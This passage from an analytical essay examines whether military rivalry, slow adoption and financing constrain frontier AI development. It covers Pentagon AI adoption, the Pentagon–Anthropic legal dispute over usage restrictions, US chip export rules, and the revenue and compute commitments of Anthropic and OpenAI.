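If Ding is right, a government that wants lasting power should care more about training engineers and getting ordinary firms to use AI than about having the best model a few months early. Success in the rivalry would then depend on the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The forecasters can reply that machine tools did not do the research for the next generation of machine tools. If AI does most of AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one before anyone else's economy had time to adjust. Ding's historical cases can't test that possibility. Even if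 Ding is right, governments might race to the frontier because their officials believe otherwise.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, explains why armies often fail to use what they already have. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The Royal Navy had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its commanders mostly saw aircraft as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to use carriers as their main striking force. Britain had the ships, the money and a head start, so the difficult part was reorganising its navy around carriers.

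On this theory, chatbots should spread quickly through an army because they cost little per person and don't change the chain of command. Software that helps choose targets should spread more slowly, because commanders have to decide who may overrule it and who is responsible for its mistakes, and units have to train differently.

### What the Pentagon has adopted

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The AI Futures Project had expected this to happen later, and pointed out that nothing similar happened in its scenario until late 2026.

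Chatbots then spread quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. About 80,000 of its staff were using commercial AI tools that month, and 1.5 million were by June, according to Fortune (2026). In September an official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). By April the staff had also built 100,000 AI agents to help with their jobs.

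The published figures don't agree well. A day after that report, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. In June, Constantin (2026) had described all 1.5 million users as daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, three times the September estimate of half a million. The September estimate would be about 17% of the department's personnel. In the Gallup poll of early 2026, 13% of American employees used AI at work every day, so the Pentagon may be only slightly ahead of ordinary employers, and it had several more months to reach that level.

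Much of this use is office work, and Fortune notes that nobody has yet established whether the results are any good. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining and analysing military data, is closer to combat. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 with drone footage, and more than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An official said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). But after nine years, 100,000 users are only about 3% of the department, although most of its staff may never need Maven. GenAI.mil reached far more people in ten months, a difference that Horowitz's theory predicts.

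Security vetting also slows adoption in the armed forces. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Anthropic had to go through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America, but the new name reflects its ambitions more than its progress.

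### Does military demand improve the models?

So far the Pentagon has mostly bought models that companies had already developed for other customers. Its payments are a small part of what those companies spend. Even if the Pentagon had paid OpenAI the full $200 million of its contract in a single year, that would have covered about 1% of OpenAI's projected bill for research computing in 2026.

Labs may not learn much from military use either. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. It also couldn't see the risk scores that a monitoring system attached to users' requests. If an analyst spent a month correcting Claude's mistakes, Anthropic might never find out. The Pentagon could therefore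 use a model heavily without creating the feedback loop that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

Military demand could compete with research for chips. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that the department doesn't have enough computing capacity. Harper reports that he wants models of the right size for each job, to keep down the cost of running them. This suggests the department is looking for smaller models and isn't pushing hard for larger ones.

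Larger purchases or secret programmes could change this, though outsiders would probably learn of secret programmes late. At present, military rivalry might speed up frontier AI development more through politics than through military spending. A government that sees leading labs as military assets may protect them from regulation and help them get electricity and data centres.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

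War can also produce training data that nobody could collect in peacetime. Reed thinks holders of such data have much more power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as a country using its data as leverage.

Ukraine has a large amount of drone video to offer. In December 2024 the journalist Max Hunder reported for a news agency that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had collected 2 million hours of it from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022.

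This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that some skills depend on real-world experience. But the safety concerns that slowed self-driving cars matter less in war, because an army that loses drones every day has much less reason to hold back an untested one. A single country in desperate need can therefore generate a lot of experience, even if other armies adopt AI slowly.

The resulting skills are fairly narrow. Combat footage can help a drone recognise a vehicle or stay on course when jamming cuts its radio link, but it would do little to make a language model better at law, medicine or AI research. Ukraine's data is therefore good evidence that rivalry speeds up military AI, though only weak evidence that it speeds up frontier AI.

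### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test of whether a government will override a company's caution came in 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon was allowed to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had not treated these restrictions as a security risk.

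In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms.

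On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

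Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Anthropic had no back door into it once it was in use. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

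The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

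On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the second law stands.

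The government behaved much as the forecasters would expect. It punished a supplier for keeping two safety restrictions, and the appeals court gave the government more latitude because of a war. But the immediate effect was slower military use of one of the best models. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude, which Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities", though it still wanted access to Claude for up to six months.

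None of this stopped Anthropic from training new models. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so any effect the dispute had on the frontier was probably to slow it a little. Concern about national security also led the government to force the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, so the same concern can lead a government either to remove precautions or to impose them.

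### Slowing down a rival

A government can also try to win a race by slowing its rival. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. To limit this, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

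Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

Suppose Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, and each is three months behind the frontier at release. Its lag grows to nine months just before the next release, and averages six. If the rule slowed Moonshot to one model a year, each still three months behind at release, the lag would grow to 15 months and average nine, so the rule would have set the company back by three months on average. The loss would be larger if having fewer chips also made each model worse, and smaller if Moonshot obtained licences, used Chinese chips or found more efficient methods.

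This is an institutional limit on capability, and it applies however quickly Chinese hospitals or courts adopt AI. It restricts computing power, which labs need whatever training method they use. But it limits only Chinese labs, while the leading American companies, which build the most capable models, keep their access to chips.

The rule could still affect the frontier indirectly. A longer lead over China would make a delay like Anthropic's less risky, because six weeks is only about a sixth of a nine-month lead. American labs might not use the lead to delay, because they are also racing one another.

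## Paying for frontier training

American labs can buy advanced chips without a licence, but they still have to pay for them. This gives the capability claim a financial form with three premises:

1. Each generation of models needs more computing power than the last.
2. Investors and lenders will pay for that power only if they expect customers to cover the cost eventually.
3. Revenue from customers grows only as fast as people and firms adopt AI.

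If all three are true, slow adoption limits the money available for training, even if models have nothing to learn from their users. When a hospital doesn't buy AI, developers lose the revenue as well as anything their models could have learned from being used there.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their speed limit on learning and safety instead. Anthropic makes the financial argument most plainly, in the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, it would not have the cash to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy. The company also expects its growth rate to fall over time.

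Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this doesn't show that a shortfall is likely. But uncertainty about customers already affects how much computing power Anthropic buys. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it has about a 90% chance of exceeding. Suppose the median revenue forecast for a year is $200 billion and the 10th percentile is $100 billion. A company that plans for the lower figure may buy only half the computing power it could probably afford.

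### What training costs

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3 billion on computing power for training, $1 billion on computing power for other research and $1.8 billion on running its models for users, according to Epoch AI. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, quadrupling each year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

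Most of Anthropic's computing power goes to research. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

The training run that produces a finished model takes only a small part of a lab's research budget. Epoch AI estimates that such runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. At OpenAI, most of the rest went to experiments and other research.

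The first premise has at least one exception. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the old trend to resume, partly because companies had kept building data centres. So a lab can sometimes improve its models without a bigger training run, but the leading labs have still needed bigger budgets to do so.

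### Revenue and commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing quickly, but only Anthropic comes close to covering its costs. The table combines figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
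| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. Including them, it had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blames computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than power under long contracts. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and its adjusted loss grew to $10.9 billion even as its margin improved. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

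At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. In early November it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing power, and a week later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, more than all of its current revenue. But the real schedule is far from even. These are the amounts from the amended filing, as EconoTimes reports them, with the yearly averages worked out:

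| Period | Committed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is only slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the current pace. To reach $117 billion a year by the autumn of 2027, revenue would have to grow by about 15% a quarter, a third of its latest growth rate. That would still leave nothing for salaries or other expenses. Computing took up nearly 60% of revenue in the third quarter. If that share stayed the same, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its current revenue.

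About $214 billion of the commitments in the earlier total are conditional or can still be cancelled, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. In June, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

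### Just enough product

Cotra suspects that labs depend on customers less than the financial argument implies. In a conversation with Narayanan, she said that AI companies put in "just enough to keep investors excited for the next round" while they pursue AGI and superintelligence. She imagined a lab that wouldn't bother to build a great personal assistant, because doing so would be much easier once the lab had far stronger AI. On this view, investors are paying for a chance at an enormous payoff, so slow adoption today needn't worry them as long as they still believe in that payoff.

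Narayanan agreed that this was the strategy and said some executives had stated it openly. But he disagreed about how much work the "minimum" product takes, and thought companies had been forced, perhaps reluctantly, to put much more into products than they had hoped. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor suggested that companies were starting to accept that they might have to succeed by building products and encouraging adoption, rather than by racing to superintelligence and counting on it to remove every obstacle.

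Narayanan has been largely right about the amount of work. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, pursued business customers and built the kind of personal assistant that Cotra thought a lab might skip. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had once called a last resort (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). A company that only had to keep its investors excited would probably not have done that. Still, in August OpenAI expected advertising to bring in about $1 billion a year, about 2% of its total annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September.

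Cotra's account fits the spending better, because a company that devotes four fifths of its computing power to future models is clearly not treating its current products as the goal. Product work can also help research. Advertising does nothing for the next model, but labs use the coding agents they sell in their own research, so improving those agents serves both purposes.

### Where the money comes from

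About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers that each pay over $1 million a year. Landymore attributes Anthropic's lead among businesses to its coding tools, and reports that OpenAI's president says his company now also gets most of its revenue from businesses. None of these figures separates coding from other work, so they can't show how much the labs depend on coding.

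In the national survey of American workers, the share of work hours spent using generative AI fell between May and August 2026, yet revenue at both companies rose by nearly half between the second quarter and the third. The survey covers one country, while the companies sell around the world, and a single quarter's dip may be noise. But the spread of AI to new workers can't easily explain so much growth. Existing customers probably used far more of it, especially through agents that can work for hours on one request.

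A small number of heavy users can bring in a lot of money. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If 100,000 people elsewhere used that much and paid for it, they would bring in $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's current revenue.

So the third premise is wrong if "adoption" means adoption by most institutions. Programmers took up AI quickly, and they and a few other eager groups may be able to pay for the next generation of models while courts and hospitals contribute little. But income from a few groups is less secure than income spread across many industries. Several labs sell coding agents, and competition pushes prices down. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

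A few uses are also unlikely to pay for frontier training for long. In May, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. PitchBook estimated that justifying this valuation would take $345–450 billion in revenue in 2030, five to seven times the current pace. Anthropic would need 575,000 to 750,000 customers who each use as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, or many more ordinary ones. It would probably have to sell a great deal to industries that have been slow to adopt AI.

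### How long could others pay?

Investors were still willing to pay in November 2026, during a sharp fall in AI shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That week, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, put the expected price at $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

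A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a lab to raise money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the lab already has. If a company raises $100 billion and is then worth $2 trillion, its new investors own 5% of it. If it is then worth only $500 billion, they own 20%, and the existing owners may prefer to spend less on chips.

Anthropic already has enough money to operate for years without revenue growth. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the share sale brings that to roughly $225 billion. Its costs, excluding computing, share-based pay and the donation scheme, are about $18 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would have $50 billion a year left for computing. That would be $21 billion less than its commitments in the first year and $67 billion less in each year after that, and its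 reserves would cover the gap until late 2030. If revenue fell by half, they would last until about mid-2029.

This crude estimate assumes that the lenders keep the credit available and that Anthropic cancels nothing and buys no more computing power than it has already promised to. Anthropic would also cut spending before it had almost run out of money. OpenAI is more exposed, because at its third-quarter rate it needs about $44 billion a year in outside funding just to cover its adjusted losses.

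A lab with a rich parent company has more protection. Google can pay for AI with profits from its other businesses. Even so, it planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026). The largest cloud companies have also been borrowing heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

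The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a lab that uses the money to rent the cloud company's chips. The cloud company's sales then look like evidence of demand for AI, although it paid for some of that demand itself. Rivals also depend on one another. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic couldn't pay, SpaceX would lose income that might help fund xAI's models.

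This makes parent companies a less reliable backup. They would be most likely to cut spending when investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue across the industry, which is also when independent labs would most need help. The Bank warns that the cloud companies' commitments could come under strain in that situation.

Governments could pay instead. The Pentagon's AI contracts have been tiny by comparison, but the United States spends more than ten times as much on defence each year as Anthropic owes for computing power over the next twelve months. A government that feared losing a race to a rival might keep a lab going however few customers it had, and training would then no longer depend on adoption. But the Bank of England also says that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, so a rescue might be hard to afford during a wider financial crisis.

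### What a funding stop would slow first

A lab that ran short of money would probably start by ordering fewer new data centres and giving up expensive short-term computing power. The chips it already had would keep working. Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, so if customers left, Anthropic might at first have spare chips to use for research. Based on its spending in the first half of 2026, if customer use fell by half, that would free enough computing power to increase research computing by about an eighth.

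The harm would come later, as computing power grew more slowly. Suppose the next big advance needs ten times as much computing power as a lab has now. If the lab's computing power triples every year, it will reach that level in about 2.1 years. If growth falls to 50% a year, it will take 5.7 years. Better methods would shrink this difference. If they also tripled what the lab could do with each chip every year, the same advance would take about 1.0 year with fast growth and 1.5 years with slow growth.

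But researchers need computing power to find better methods. Final training runs take up little of the research budget and produce the models that customers pay for, so a lab would be more likely to cut experiments, including those run by its own AI agents. That would weaken the recursive self-improvement that the forecasters expect to drive progress.

Whether slow adoption limits capabilities in this way therefore depends on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives. The forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Anthropic could pay for its computing power until well after that, even if its revenue stopped growing now. If one is still years away at the end of 2027, the labs will face much larger bills and will probably need customers far beyond programming to pay them.
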